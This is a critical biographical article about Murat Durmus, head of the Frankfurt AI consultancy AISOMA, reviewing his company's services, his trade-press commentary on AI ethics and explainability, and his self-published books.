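# Murat Durmus: head of the AI consultancy AISOMA and author on AI ethics

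## His career and the company AISOMA

Murat Durmus is a German entrepreneur and author. He founded and runs AISOMA AG, a small consultancy for artificial intelligence and data analysis in Frankfurt am Main. He also writes short popular books on AI, ethics and thinking, some of them self-published, such as *AI is Much More Than Technology* (2023). He writes for people outside the field, in aphorisms, reading lists and brief explanations, and offers much of his work free online, including *Beyond the Algorithm*, a book chapter on LinkedIn. Much of his writing concerns AI ethics, the study of right and wrong in building and using AI, including fairness, privacy and responsibility. He also writes about explainable AI (XAI), methods that let people understand why an AI system gave a particular result.

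Most public information about his career comes from his own profile on Thinkers360, a commercial directory where consultants and speakers list their own articles, books and appearances. The profile is a decent guide to what he did and when, but not to how much it mattered. For example, the four items under "Journal Publications" are pieces in the trade and business press, not academic papers. Durmus has 223 points under the directory's own formula, including 110 for writing and 20 for entrepreneurship. The directory also scores him between 30 and 32 in each of some two dozen fields, from 5G to sustainability. Startups rank slightly ahead of AI, but these scores don't mean much.

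Durmus names no degree, university or employer before 2017, either there or in the author's note to *AI is Much More Than Technology*. Patricia Gautrin, who interviewed him in French in 2021, introduced him as an engineer but did not give his field or school. On Thinkers360 he claims industry experience in engineering and construction, in high tech and electronics, and in professional services, but names no companies or years.

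### The founding of AISOMA

Durmus dates the founding of the company to 4 July 2017. AISOMA is an AG (*Aktiengesellschaft*), a German company limited by shares. This legal form is fairly demanding for a small consultancy, since the law requires at least €50,000 of share capital and a supervisory board of three people, but it makes it easy to bring in shareholders. AISOMA seems to have looked for some early on. BounceWatch's *AISOMA AG*, an entry in a database of young companies, lists a pre-seed round on 27 July 2017 and a seed round on 21 May 2018. Such rounds usually pay for a company's first staff and products. The entry gives neither the amounts raised nor the investors.

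Durmus gave a founder interview in AISOMA's first weeks. He lists it under 28 August 2017 with the title "Geduld. Nicht mit der Brechstange Sachen erzwingen!" (roughly, "Patience. Don't force things with a crowbar!"). Its summary presents AISOMA as a supplier of predictive analytics, machine learning and data visualisation. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program works out rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Predictive analytics applies such methods to a company's past records to estimate what will happen next. These services were conventional for a data firm in 2017 and did not include work on ethics.

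### What the firm sells

AISOMA's work, as the firm describes it across several directories, runs from advice to finished software.

AISOMA starts by advising clients, helping them turn a business goal into a design for an AI system. On Thinkers360, it offers to take on clients whatever their "big data maturity level", including companies that have barely begun to put their data in order. It markets this as vendor-neutral consulting, meaning that it claims not to be tied to any one supplier's products. The phrase heads its entry on Clutch, a directory of business-service firms, and the German equivalent is part of its website's title.

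The firm then builds a prototype to fit the client's requirements, using only proven software libraries and tools, according to the company text on ensun, a search engine for suppliers. Buying a prototype early makes sense because a company's records may not contain a usable pattern, and a small working version tests that before the client has paid for the whole system.

The next step is the models, which AISOMA divides into predictive and prescriptive. Predictive maintenance, one of the firm's listed specialities, shows the difference. A predictive model compares a machine's sensor readings with those that came before earlier breakdowns and estimates how likely the machine is to fail within, say, the next month. A prescriptive model then weighs the cost of the repair against the cost of a failure and recommends an action, such as replacing a bearing at the next planned stop.

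The last part is ordinary software engineering, and in many projects it is the largest. A model is of little use to a client until software feeds it fresh data and shows its results to the people who have to act on them. AISOMA says it builds this software to order, with data scientists, visualisation specialists and software developers on one team.

The firm has pitched these skills to different industries. Its articles on ensun cover healthcare, the use of chatbots to make software easier to operate, and financial technology. In the finance article, AISOMA expected chatbots and robo-advisors, programs that manage investments automatically, to change banking and insurance considerably within a few years. It also saw an opportunity in products for businesses, since most of the new ones were for private customers.

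AISOMA's services have since changed with the market. According to its website text, as reproduced by the company database Motherbase, it offers conversational AI, computer vision (software that interprets images), edge computing (running programs on or near the device that collects the data, not in a distant data centre) and the fine-tuning of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller set of examples, perhaps a client's own documents, so that it does a particular job better. Hardly anyone sold this service in 2017. None of these descriptions lists AI ethics, the subject Durmus is best known for writing about, as a service.

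### Size, prices and clients

AISOMA is very small. BounceWatch lists six employees, Clutch between two and nine, and ensun between one and ten. These figures are consistent, though such directories often get them from the company itself. On Clutch, the firm lists "connections to a network of experts" among its strengths, so it may well bring in outsiders for larger jobs.

Clutch lists AISOMA's rate as $100 to $149 an hour, with a minimum project of $5,000. The minimum would pay for 34 to 50 hours of work, or about a week for one person. That would cover a consultation or a modest prototype, but not a complete system.

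There is no public list of AISOMA's clients. On ensun, the firm refers to experience from "numerous" client projects but names none, and Clutch has no client reviews of it. Motherbase lists "corporate interactions" between AISOMA and several large organisations, including Cisco, Deutsche Telekom, Schneider Electric, Lufthansa Industry Solutions and the research organisation Fraunhofer. These entries do not establish that the organisations were customers, since Motherbase draws them from tweets and articles and files nearly all of them under "other". It lists the one with the engineering group ABB, from April 2019, as an event and marks it as neither an investment nor a partnership. AISOMA may still have had clients, as small consultancies often work under confidentiality agreements, but outsiders have no finished project by which to judge the firm.

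### Durmus as a voice in the trade press

The company gave Durmus a platform. In May 2018, nine days after the seed round, he published a conversation with Thomas Schräder, who managed the ventilation section (*Allgemeine Lufttechnik*) of the VDMA, Germany's mechanical engineering association. The section has more than 300 member companies, which make refrigeration, heat pumps, air conditioning, air filters and drying equipment. These manufacturers were obvious potential customers for AISOMA, which offered predictive maintenance. Durmus filed the conversation under innovation and the "internet of things", which means connecting machines and sensors to a network. He also lists the September 2018 autumn meeting of EMINT, another industry association, among his speaking engagements. A Fraunhofer institute for microelectronics hosted the meeting alongside an event for startups.

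In November 2019 the news agency pressetext quoted Durmus in a story on how people react to insults from robots. He argued that an AI system with a richer vocabulary can provoke stronger emotions if someone has trained it to do so, and that with the right wording it hardly matters whether people know they are talking to a machine. He said the system activates the right synapses, and that humans are not so different from automatons in this respect. This is loose neuroscience, but it is an early sign of his interest in how machines affect their users.

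His most substantial contribution that month was to IT-Director, a German magazine for IT managers, which ran an article on AI as a service on 14 November and an interview with Durmus six days later. With AI as a service, a company rents AI functions from a cloud provider instead of building them in-house. HECTOR School's *Artificial Intelligence as a Service*, a course page from the business school of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes the difficulty of adopting and integrating AI as the main obstacle for companies, one that still keeps most of them from using it. Renting removes much of that difficulty because the customer sends its data to the provider's servers and receives a result, without having to hire specialists or buy hardware.

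Durmus praised these advantages in the interview but warned companies not to become too dependent on the provider. This dependence grows gradually as a company's developers write programs around one provider's interface and its staff learn that provider's tools. A model trained on the provider's platform may also be impossible to move to another. If the provider then raises its prices or drops the service, the customer can pay more or rebuild its systems, and rebuilding becomes more expensive with every year of use.

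Durmus had a commercial reason to give this warning, because a manager who worries about dependence on one supplier might pay for vendor-neutral advice. The warning was still sound. Kompetenzzentrum Öffentliche IT, a German research centre for public-sector computing, later studied in more detail how far the federal administration depends on the suppliers of large language models. Its researchers assessed projects by whether the administration could switch to another supplier, shape the technology itself, and influence its existing suppliers. They found that the government's own systems already made outside products unnecessary for many typical uses.

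Few companies have a government's resources, and for the rest the alternative to renting software is often to commission it from a firm like AISOMA. These clients also depend on their supplier, and if only half a dozen people built a system, the client is in trouble when they leave. AISOMA's policy of using only proven libraries and tools reduces this risk because another developer could more easily take over the work. But a client would also want to own the code and have good documentation, and the firm mentions neither in its public descriptions.

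Durmus called himself CEO and founder of AISOMA in the author's note to *AI is Much More Than Technology*, published in March 2023. Clutch still listed the company in June 2026, at Thurn-und-Taxis-Platz 6 in Frankfurt, but did not name its chief executive.

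## How he came to write about AI ethics

The earliest entries on Durmus's Thinkers360 profile concern products, startups and industry associations. AI ethics first appears there on 21 October 2019, when he posted slides on the subject and on algorithmic bias, a program's tendency to treat some groups of people worse than others. The profile lists 25 articles from then until July 2021, but three appear twice, months apart, so about 22 are different pieces.

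Durmus's ethics slides came before his articles on AI strategy, and he kept writing business advice for another year, so the dates don't fit the story of a businessman who later discovered ethics. On 21 February 2020 he warned that companies with no plans for machine learning would lose their place in the market. The next day he asked whether companies need a chief AI ethics officer.

In *A Selection of Valuable Resources around AI*, an undated reading list on LinkedIn, Durmus writes that the listed sources helped him form a "holistic view" of AI, especially of its ethical implications for society and the economy. He does not explain there why he took up the subject.

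### Arguments, explainers and reading lists

At the end of 2019 Durmus wrote mostly about how companies should approach AI. In a German article on 26 November he called AI a transforming technology, not a revolutionary one, and said its reputation as a cure-all far exceeded what it could do. On 17 December he set out six pillars of an AI strategy, because he believed most people, especially managers, still did not know how best to apply machine learning.

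Ten days later he wrote about jobs and was much less relaxed. He said the transition had already begun and people should not assume they had plenty of time to think about how AI would affect them. Nobody could accurately predict how AI would develop, he argued, and even the experts disagreed. This is reasonable, since anyone unsure how fast a change will come has to allow for it coming quickly.

In January 2020 Durmus published an introduction to five methods of explainable AI. He presented them as a way to understand "black box" systems, whose results even their designers cannot explain, and connected them with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. One common technique is to change a single input and see whether the result changes. If a program refuses a loan but approves the same application with a different postcode, the postcode made the difference. In October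 2020 Durmus added that explanations are useful even where no law requires them, because they can help users trust that a system is making good decisions. But a bank that wants its customers' trust may prefer a reassuring explanation to the accurate one a customer needs to contest a refusal.

Durmus was busiest in the autumn of 2020, when he published nine articles between 7 October and 9 November. Much of their ethics content consists of lists. He collected papers on explainable AI, AI for human well-being, and AI governance, meaning the rules and responsibilities by which an organisation controls its AI. "Data Ethics: 7 Points to Consider" is a checklist. He also included a few one-line opinions, such as that deep learning is a sledgehammer to crack a nut. Deep learning is the branch of machine learning behind today's language models, which AISOMA now fine-tunes as a paid service.

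The most practical of the lists names eleven fairness tools, among them Fairlearn, AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas. Such software checks a model's decisions for differences between groups. If a lender's model approves 60 of every 100 men who apply and 45 of every 100 women, the software reports a gap of 15 percentage points. It may also compare how often the model rejects men and women who would have repaid. Closing the first gap can widen the second, so somebody has to decide which matters more, because software cannot settle that ethical question.

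The lists point readers to other people's work, and some of Durmus's own explanations also draw on it. He evidently copied the definition of AI ethics from Wikipedia, since his summary of the 2019 slides still contains "citation needed", the tag Wikipedia's editors attach to unsupported statements.

His LinkedIn selection is more useful. Its twelve items are mostly practical guidance from public bodies, research projects and professional societies. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, contributed to three of them. Durmus calls the institute's guide to AI ethics and safety in the public sector, by David Leslie, a "Must-Read". Others cover children's rights, technical standards in the EU's draft AI law, and ways to audit AI systems. Someone introducing AI into a hospital or a council office could start with this selection.

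### The insulting robot

A month after his first ethics slides, Durmus told pressetext that well-chosen words from a machine can move even people who know it is a machine. Judging by its date and headline ("Robot insults hurt people", in translation), the story was probably about a Carnegie Mellon University experiment. In *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions*, Roth, Reig and colleagues (2019) had 40 people play a game against Pepper, a humanoid robot that talked throughout.

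In each of 35 rounds, the player chose one of eight gates to attack. Every gate had a reward, a penalty and a stated probability that a guard stood behind it. To score the most points, a player would compare the gates by multiplying each reward by the chance of no guard, then subtracting the penalty multiplied by the chance of a guard. A gate with a reward of 8, a penalty of 4 and a one-in-four chance of a guard is worth 6 minus 1, or 5 points on average. Half the players heard encouraging remarks from Pepper, and half heard discouraging ones, such as that they were terrible players. The remarks did not depend on how well anyone was playing.

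Roth and colleagues scored how rationally people played, with zero meaning random choices and higher scores meaning that players favoured the better gates more strongly. The score was 0.58 with encouragement and 0.51 with discouragement. In their model, a gate worth one point more than another was therefore about 1.8 times as likely to attract an encouraged player, and about 1.7 times as likely to attract a discouraged one. The difference is small, and the researchers report no test of whether it could be chance. Among the players who later returned for a second session, the first-session score was lower with encouragement (0.23) than with discouragement (0.39).

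The BBC's *'Rude' robot able to distract gamers* reported that players did worse when the robot was rude. But 16 of the 20 discouraged players beat the robot, compared with 15 of the 20 encouraged ones.

The evidence on feelings is better. Players who heard the discouraging remarks were less happy after the game and liked it less, and both differences were statistically significant. One said the robot "kept making me doubt myself".

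This supports part of what Durmus told pressetext. Everyone in the experiment could see that the opponent was a robot, and its words still affected their mood. But no group played against a person, or against a machine they took for a person, so the experiment cannot show that knowing the opponent is a robot makes little difference. One player disliked some of Pepper's remarks but did not blame the robot, because someone had programmed it that way. Roth and colleagues suggest that such awareness may have softened the effect.

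The experiment did not test his claim about richer vocabularies, and Pepper's vocabulary was very plain. Its software filled blanks in stock sentences, choosing words partly by using a dictionary that rates how positive or negative they are. Replacing "great" with "terrible" in "You are a great player" was enough to lower people's spirits.

Fei Fang, one of the researchers, told the BBC that this matters outside the laboratory because, in online shopping, a machine may not have the same goals as the customer. A shop could use well-chosen words to sell people things they don't need. In his quoted remarks, Durmus describes the power of such a machine but doesn't discuss whether a company should use it.

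### Do companies need a chief AI ethics officer?

Durmus's most developed argument on ethics in these years is "Do Companies need a Chief AI-Ethics Officer?", which he listed in February 2020 and again, with a different opening, in April 2021. He observes that companies increasingly use machine learning because the world produces more and more data. He thinks they have little choice, because AI seems to be the only "efficient" way to keep control of the data and make money from it fairly quickly, and because their future competitiveness depends on it. AI ethics, he says, is still discussed mostly in universities, although many companies have begun to take it seriously. He concludes that graduates of philosophy and ethics will be in high demand to examine AI-related processes "through a human lens". He doesn't plainly answer yes to the title's question in either opening, but his forecast suggests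 that he leans that way.

The idea predated Durmus's article. Kay Firth-Butterfield took such a post at an AI startup in 2014 and had to define the job from scratch. In 2017 she publicly urged other companies to create the post. She describes her job in the World Economic Forum's *5 ways companies can adopt ethical AI* (2020), published a month before Durmus's article. She could take concerns to the board, organised a panel of advisers, and worked with product teams from the start of each product.

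The forecast about philosophers was not new either. At a 2018 education conference in Bangalore, the consultant Pratik Dattani said companies needed philosophy graduates as chief ethics officers. *Philosophy graduates will be in great demand by 2030*, a post on a philosophy blog, objected to the press report of the event. The blogger worried that philosophers would learn to play the expert at companies and deliver assessments on demand.

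Durmus's argument is weakest where it moves from the need for ethics to the need for philosophers. A company may well need someone to ask whether a system is fair, but that person could be a lawyer, a sociologist or an engineer. Minevich and Rossi (2021), in *Why you should hire a chief AI ethics officer*, want someone who knows the technology, social science and business strategy. A philosophy degree alone supplies none of these. Durmus came close to their view in a line from his 2021 book, which he quotes at the end of the LinkedIn list. In it, he asks for more people with strong machine-learning skills who come from the human, social, life or environmental sciences.

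The officer also needs authority, because without it a philosopher could examine a company's AI from any perspective and change nothing. Sweidan (2021), in *The Chief AI Ethics Officer*, asked whether such an officer would be a champion or a PR stunt. An interviewee in Computer Weekly said the officer should report to the chief executive, the risk committee or the board, and should have the authority to pause any model that endangers fairness or safety.

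### How the forecast has fared

Durmus gave no date or number, which makes his forecast hard to refute, but it looked poor for the first few years. According to WorkLife (2023), the job site ZipRecruiter counted over 12,000 listings for AI ethics roles in 2021 and just over 11,000 in 2022, but only 1,139 in 2023 up to mid-June. At that pace, the 2023 total would have been about 2,500, less than a quarter of the 2022 figure. ZipRecruiter's chief economist attributed the fall to wider economic trends in the technology industry. If so, companies treated ethics as something they could cut when money was short.

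The post of chief AI ethics officer did not catch on. Firth-Butterfield wrote in The Innovator's *The Case For Appointing A Chief AI Ethics Officer* (2024) that "far too few organizations" had created one. Companies were willing to create senior AI posts, as the number with a head of AI had almost tripled in five years, but they mostly wanted someone to oversee AI in general.

Philosophers have done better than the post Durmus had in mind for them. By June 2026 they were in high demand at AI companies, according to Semafor's *AI revolution boosts work for philosophers*, which quotes a philosophy graduate calling this "probably the best time to be a philosopher since Aristotle". Amanda Askell works at Anthropic, and The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* names Iason Gabriel and Henry Shevlin at Google DeepMind. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind at New York University, says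 in Humanists Australia's *Philosophy Matters* that demand for philosophers with AI training is, if anything, outstripping supply.

Durmus was right that AI would create work for philosophers, but he was writing about companies in general, and the best evidence comes from a small group of AI developers. These developers want help shaping how their models think and behave, whereas Durmus expected philosophers to examine how companies use AI. Chalmers is also speaking of philosophers who know about AI, and most philosophy graduates don't know about it. Some people still suspect a PR stunt. The Week reports that critics accuse the industry of "ethics-washing", or hiring ethicists to look responsible.

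### The interviews of 2021 and the question of extreme risk

Durmus gave three interviews in four weeks in 2021, shortly after he published *The AI Thought Book*. On 20 May he discussed the book, the future of AI and its regulation on The Ravit Show, an online interview programme. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act a month earlier. On 8 June Patricia Gautrin published an interview with him in French about the myths and fears surrounding AI, and introduced him as someone interested in AI ethics and data governance. On 17 June he appeared on the podcast of the Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law, in an episode called "Beyond the Hype". He had also complained about AI's inflated reputation in 2019.

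His Thinkers360 profile lists the subject of each interview but none of his answers, so it doesn't show whether the fears he discussed with Gautrin included loss of control, the possibility that people could no longer correct or stop an advanced AI system. Some researchers consider this a danger to all of humanity.

His articles are mainly about bias, transparency, personal data and jobs. None of the titles or summaries on the profile from 2019 to 2021 mentions loss of control or human extinction, and none of the twelve items on his LinkedIn list is about either. The list ends with a short video of quotations on the dangers of AI, but he does not name the dangers.

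In his April 2021 article "The Criminal Potential of Artificial Intelligence", Durmus describes how criminals could use AI to predict what people or institutions will do and find their weak points, fake material for extortion or for ruining reputations, and carry out acts too dangerous or too fast for a human. In each example, a person decides to commit the crime and uses AI to do it.

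## His books in order of publication

Durmus had already published the article on crime when he posted it on 28 April 2021. Five weeks earlier, he had included a text with almost the same title as an appendix to *The AI Thought Book*, his first book on AI. In October 2022 he used the title again for a 17-page article in *Mindful AI*. He often reuses material across posts and books, so he has written less than one would expect from the number of his titles.

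### The AI Thought Book and the quotation collections

*The AI Thought Book* came out as an e-book on 23 March 2021. According to Durmus on Thinkers360, it contains his own sayings under eight headings, such as AI ethics, XAI and the future of work, followed by three introductory essays and four appendices. The appendices are the text on crime, a glossary, a short history of AI and a list of achievements in the field since 2010.

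Durmus had liked this kind of writing since he was young. In *Mindful AI*, he recalls devouring the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor who wrote philosophical notes to himself. He writes that he had not thought of publishing a book of his own sayings until friends and readers on social media persuaded him. He believes a quotation can sometimes give "insights that a hundred books can't".

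*The AI Thought Book Quotes*, a page on the book-rating site Goodreads, has nine of the sayings. In the best one, about cause and effect, Durmus writes that recognising a connection between two points of data is not enough, and that the system "must ask why one point affects another". Suppose a factory's records show that the machines serviced most often also break down most often. A program that only looks for connections might recommend less servicing. But technicians may service those machines often because they are in bad condition, in which case less servicing would cause more breakdowns. The saying identifies a real problem but doesn't explain how to solve it. The factory could test the effect of servicing by choosing machines at random to service more often and comparing them with the rest.

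In another saying, Durmus tells readers to fear "racist" algorithms more than racist people, because algorithms have no conscience and are much more effective. He has a point, since a prejudiced bank clerk harms only the customers they meet, while a biased program can affect every applicant. But a program is also much easier to test, because the bank can repeat an application with only the name changed, whereas a clerk would remember the first one. Durmus made a related point in 2022, when he wrote that algorithms, unlike people, don't take correction personally.

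On 26 July 2021 he followed the book with a collection of quotations from famous physicists, which he said would change readers' view of life. He later made similar collections from psychologists, the computing pioneer Alan Turing and the 13th-century poet Rumi. His page for *Mindful AI* on the self-publishing platform Leanpub, titled *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence*, lists eight other titles. Four are these collections, and two are about cognitive biases, the systematic errors people make in judgement.

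### Mindful AI

Durmus published *Mindful AI* through Amazon's self-publishing service, as a Kindle edition on 25 October 2022 and a 202-page paperback the next day. He labels it "THE AI THOUGHT BOOK Reloaded", and sayings fill its first 72 pages under the same eight headings as that earlier book. It also has a section of eight articles. Those on crime, employment and the chief AI ethics officer share their titles with his posts. Some of the sayings also began as posts, such as one from November 2019 in which he called AI a transforming technology and not a revolutionary one.

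In the promotional text, Durmus defines mindful AI as designing and building AI systems with awareness of their ethical, moral and societal implications. He mentions fairness, transparency, accountability and human rights. Most people who write about AI ethics would accept this definition, and the word "mindful" seems to add little to it.

The book goes beyond his earlier articles on extreme risk. Durmus writes that people still underestimate the AI control problem, the question of how to keep a highly capable AI system under human control. He says we should allow AI to "interfere fully in our lives" only after finding a satisfactory solution.

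This strict condition fits poorly with his earlier warning to companies that put off machine learning. If companies need AI to survive, few will wait for researchers to solve the control problem. The word "fully" allows some use of AI before then, so a company could let AI schedule repairs but not make irreversible decisions. But Durmus doesn't explain where full interference begins, or who would judge whether a solution is satisfactory.

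### Is technology far ahead of ethics?

*Mindful AI* mainly argues that technological developments are "far ahead" of ethical and philosophical interpretations, a claim Durmus also uses to advertise the book. He calls the gap disturbing and wants to close it as soon as possible.

His reason is that the more AI enters our lives, the more we have to consider. That gives ethicists more work, but whether they are falling behind also depends on how fast they do it. A passage on bias comes closer to evidence. He writes that biased people and institutions are already "wreaking havoc", and that biased algorithms are too. He concludes that we have achieved nothing so far and have only replaced one evil with another. He gives no example of the havoc, and "nothing" is too strong, since two years earlier he had listed eleven tools for dealing with unfair algorithms.

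There was also plenty of ethical guidance by 2022. Durmus devotes about three pages of his glossary to the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. Philosophical thinking about AI often came before the technology. In 1950, decades before any program could converse well, Turing proposed his test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that simulating a mind is not the same as having one. Durmus includes an essay called "Duplication versus Simulation", so he evidently knows this question is older than today's AI.

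He could reply that guidelines don't necessarily change what companies do. He asks for "clear and uniform ethical guidelines that must be put into practice", and the requirement to put them into practice matters most. A company that ignores a voluntary guideline faces no penalty, and one that wants to follow it may not know how. For instance, a guideline may require fair software without specifying which of the conflicting measures of fairness a lender should use.

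On this reading, the gap is between what ethicists have written and what companies do. This claim is more plausible, but it needs evidence about how companies behave, and Durmus offers none with it. This gap also needs a different remedy, because more philosophy would not close it but laws with penalties might. He seems to agree, since the first of the eight articles is called "Why we need to Regulate the use of AI Technologies".

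### The handbooks and the third collection

In early 2023 Durmus turned to programming with *A Primer to the 42 Most commonly used Machine Learning Algorithms*, which Leanpub lists as last updated on 27 January 2023. The handbook has 192 pages, or between four and five per algorithm, and includes a simple Python example for each. The entries are in nearly alphabetical order, which suits a reference book better than a course.

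The 42 entries are an odd mixture. Linear regression is a model that fits a straight line to data, while gradient descent is a method for training many different models by repeatedly making small changes to their settings that reduce their errors. GPT-3 is a specific language model made by OpenAI, and nobody could rebuild it from a simple code example. Some entries also overlap, such as hierarchical clustering and its usual form, agglomerative clustering, which starts with single items and keeps merging the most similar groups. A beginner will learn many useful names but may think the entries are all alternatives to choose from.

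The second handbook, *Machine Learning Pitfalls*, is harder to date, but Durmus probably published it in the first weeks of 2023. He mentions both *Mindful AI* and the primer in its author's note, and it is listed as his in the promotion for his March 2023 book.

This guide covers the mistakes people make at each stage of a machine-learning project, from collecting data to running the finished model. One is overfitting, when a model learns quirks of its training examples and does badly on new cases. Another is overlooking class imbalance. If 2 machines in 100 fail each month, a program that always predicts "no failure" is right 98% of the time but misses every failure. Durmus provides code for dealing with both problems.

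He treats ethics in the same practical way. The handbook includes code for checking fairness and for using LIME, a tool that makes many small changes to one case to find which inputs most affected the model's answer. A section on privacy includes differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data was used. He also includes a seven-point checklist on data ethics, the subject of a post from November 2020. A programmer could use all this at work, so the handbook comes closer than *Mindful AI* to putting ethics into practice.

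Durmus returned to sayings, essays and articles with *AI is Much More Than Technology*, which he self-published on 20 March 2023 as an e-book and a 246-page paperback. The book seems to be a third version of the same collection. It shares its subtitle, "Reflections on Artificial Intelligence", with *Mindful AI*, and its title had been a line in that book's promotion. Durmus advertised the paperback with a saying from 2021, that AI is "much more like a Tsunami" than a wave. For the e-book he reused his February 2020 forecast that graduates of philosophy and ethics would be in high demand, without changing the wording or adding evidence.

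In the 2023 title, Durmus claims that people focus too easily on what AI can do and neglect what it means for society and humanity. That is reasonable, if hardly controversial. In *Mindful AI* he had put forward a much stronger and less defensible version of the same idea, calling AI "a branch of philosophy and not of computer science". Taken literally, this is wrong, because nobody can build an AI system without computer science.

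### Beyond the Algorithm

Durmus calls his AI book *Beyond the Algorithm* a "somewhat experimental approach" and sells it as an e-book for $0.99. He posted the fourth chapter on LinkedIn without saying when the book came out, so its exact place among his books is uncertain. Aey Nopakraw's *Beyond the Algorithm: Human Wisdom for Leading in the Responsible AI Era*, which appeared in March 2026, is a different book.

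In the subtitle, Durmus calls his book an attempt to honour the human mind and adds the words "Wittgenstein Reloaded". He imitates the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), in which the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein set out seven main propositions and numbered his comments on them. Proposition 1.1 comments on proposition 1, and 1.11 comments on 1.1. The numbers show which statement each remark belongs to and how much weight Wittgenstein gave the remark.

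Durmus adds an extra point, so his first comment on 4.1 is 4.1.1 instead of 4.11. His structure is also much more regular. His proposition 4 has ten comments, from 4.1 to 4.10, each with exactly one comment of its own, and the numbers in his chapter mostly mark pairs of sentences. Wittgenstein's comments branch unevenly because some propositions need far more explanation than others.

The chapter describes a future renaissance of human consciousness, in which people depend less on AI for their thinking, value wisdom above information, and take conversation and slowness seriously again. Proposition 4 begins "If we imagine a future", so Durmus isn't predicting this renaissance. He doesn't explain why any of it would happen.

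In a few places he gives something like a reason. At 4.3 he writes that education will shift from accumulating information to cultivating wisdom, and at 4.3.1 that wisdom, unlike information, "cannot be downloaded". The argument depends on an unstated assumption that schools will concentrate on whatever machines can't supply. They could just as well teach pupils to use the machines, or cut their budgets.

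In proposition 4.2.1 he claims that curiosity leads to deeper questions when people don't get instant answers. He made a better case for this in a January 2020 post about looking up "synchronicity" in a printed encyclopedia. He took two hours to reach the entry on page 340 and read a hundred others on the way that he would never have thought to look up. One afternoon proves little, and someone who needs a fact quickly is better off with a search engine. But unlike the proposition, the story shows how a slow search can raise questions that a fast one wouldn't.

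At 4.8, Durmus calls AI "a partner on the human journey, not a leader". He comments at 4.8.1 that "AI serves to enhance human capabilities, not to replace them." AI could do that and still lead, so the comment doesn't establish 4.8, though it looks like a reason for it. A navigation app enhances a driver's abilities without replacing the driver, but it leads by choosing the route, which the driver usually follows. Enhancing some people's abilities also doesn't protect other people's jobs. If AI lets one translator do the work of three, the agency may dismiss the other two.

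Both sentences are therefore assertions. Durmus makes clear enough what he wants, and many people would want the same. But he writes that the role of AI "is redefined" without saying who redefines it. It could be the companies that build AI, the employers who buy it, legislators or users, and these groups want different things. A translation agency, for example, might be happy to have AI as a leader rather than a partner if that cost less.

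Proposition 4.10 echoes the end of the *Tractatus*, where Wittgenstein wrote that we must be silent about what we cannot speak about. Durmus writes that we cannot speak about "the journey of the human soul", then in the next line describes it as a path of self-discovery, growth and fulfilment. Wittgenstein had a similar difficulty, since by his own standard most of the *Tractatus* was nonsense, but he admitted it and told readers to throw the book away like a ladder they had climbed. Durmus adopts Wittgenstein's conclusion without the theory behind it, which held that a meaningful sentence pictures a possible state of affairs and that ethics lies outside anything such a picture can show.

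One LinkedIn reader found the chapter refreshing and called it an "impressionistic take" on AI, which is probably the fairest way to read it.

### Critical thinking, Rumi and a novel

Durmus published *Critical Thinking is Your Superpower* as a 139-page Kindle book on 12 December 2024 and as a 146-page paperback the next day. He again worries about instant answers, which he argues put critical thinking at risk. He tells readers to ask better questions, "doubt with purpose" and embrace complexity, and calls this the only way to thrive among algorithms. That is an exaggeration, since plenty of people do well by being good at something useful. But the book includes a framework, exercises and tests, so readers who agree with him can practise what he recommends.

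*Rumi in the Age of AI*, a 124-page paperback dated 10 January 2025, followed less than a month later. Durmus asks what Rumi would say to people in an age of algorithms, and combines quotations with a story. He had already published a collection called *RUMI - Drops of Enlightenment*.

His 2026 book, *Library of the Dead*, is a novel about an ageing philosopher who lives alone in a house full of books and talks to a machine. The machine also reads the underlinings, margin notes and other marks he has left in his books, and gradually reconstructs his self from them. Over one night, their conversation turns into a disturbing confrontation about memory and identity.

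The machine in this novel differs from both the partner and the leader described in *Beyond the Algorithm*. It learns things about the philosopher that he never chose to tell it, a danger that the numbered propositions in chapter 4 don't mention. The novel is an e-book, which PocketBook dates to 12 April 2026 and the bookseller Adlibris to 28 April. Apple Books lists it and a German edition, *Die Bibliothek der Toten*, under the same author as *Mindful AI* and *Rumi in the Age of AI*.

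### Ratings and the number of titles

These books have too few Goodreads ratings for the averages to mean much. *The AI Thought Book* averages 4.17 out of 5 from six ratings and has no written reviews. *Mindful AI* averages 4 from seven ratings (four five-star, one four-star and two two-star). Its only written review, posted four days after publication, opens with "Recommended" and then more or less repeats the book's description. *Critical Thinking is Your Superpower* has one four-star rating and one two-star rating.

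A low number of ratings doesn't mean the books are bad, because the number also depends on promotion. Nopakraw's book had twelve ratings and seven reviews within weeks of its release, but at least six of the reviewers had received advance copies.

The primer on algorithms has done better, with 80 readers on Leanpub. Leanpub pays authors 80% of the price, so Durmus would have earned about $511 if every reader had paid the minimum of $7.99. Sales of the Amazon paperback would add to that.

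Goodreads credits Durmus with 58 books on its page for *Mindful AI* and 66 on its page for *Critical Thinking is Your Superpower*. Both figures probably overstate the number of separate works. Booksellers' listings and his own posts account for 18, though he may well have published more. The 18 include a 2022 collection on the poet Kahlil Gibran and a 2023 guide to reducing AI's adverse impact on daily life. At least three also have German editions under their own titles, and he has sold *Mindful AI* through both Amazon and the self-publishing company Lulu. Apple Books dates the Lulu e-book to 12 November 2022. Goodreads may count some of these editions separately. It may also have credited him with books by other people called Murat Durmus, since both names are common in Turkey.
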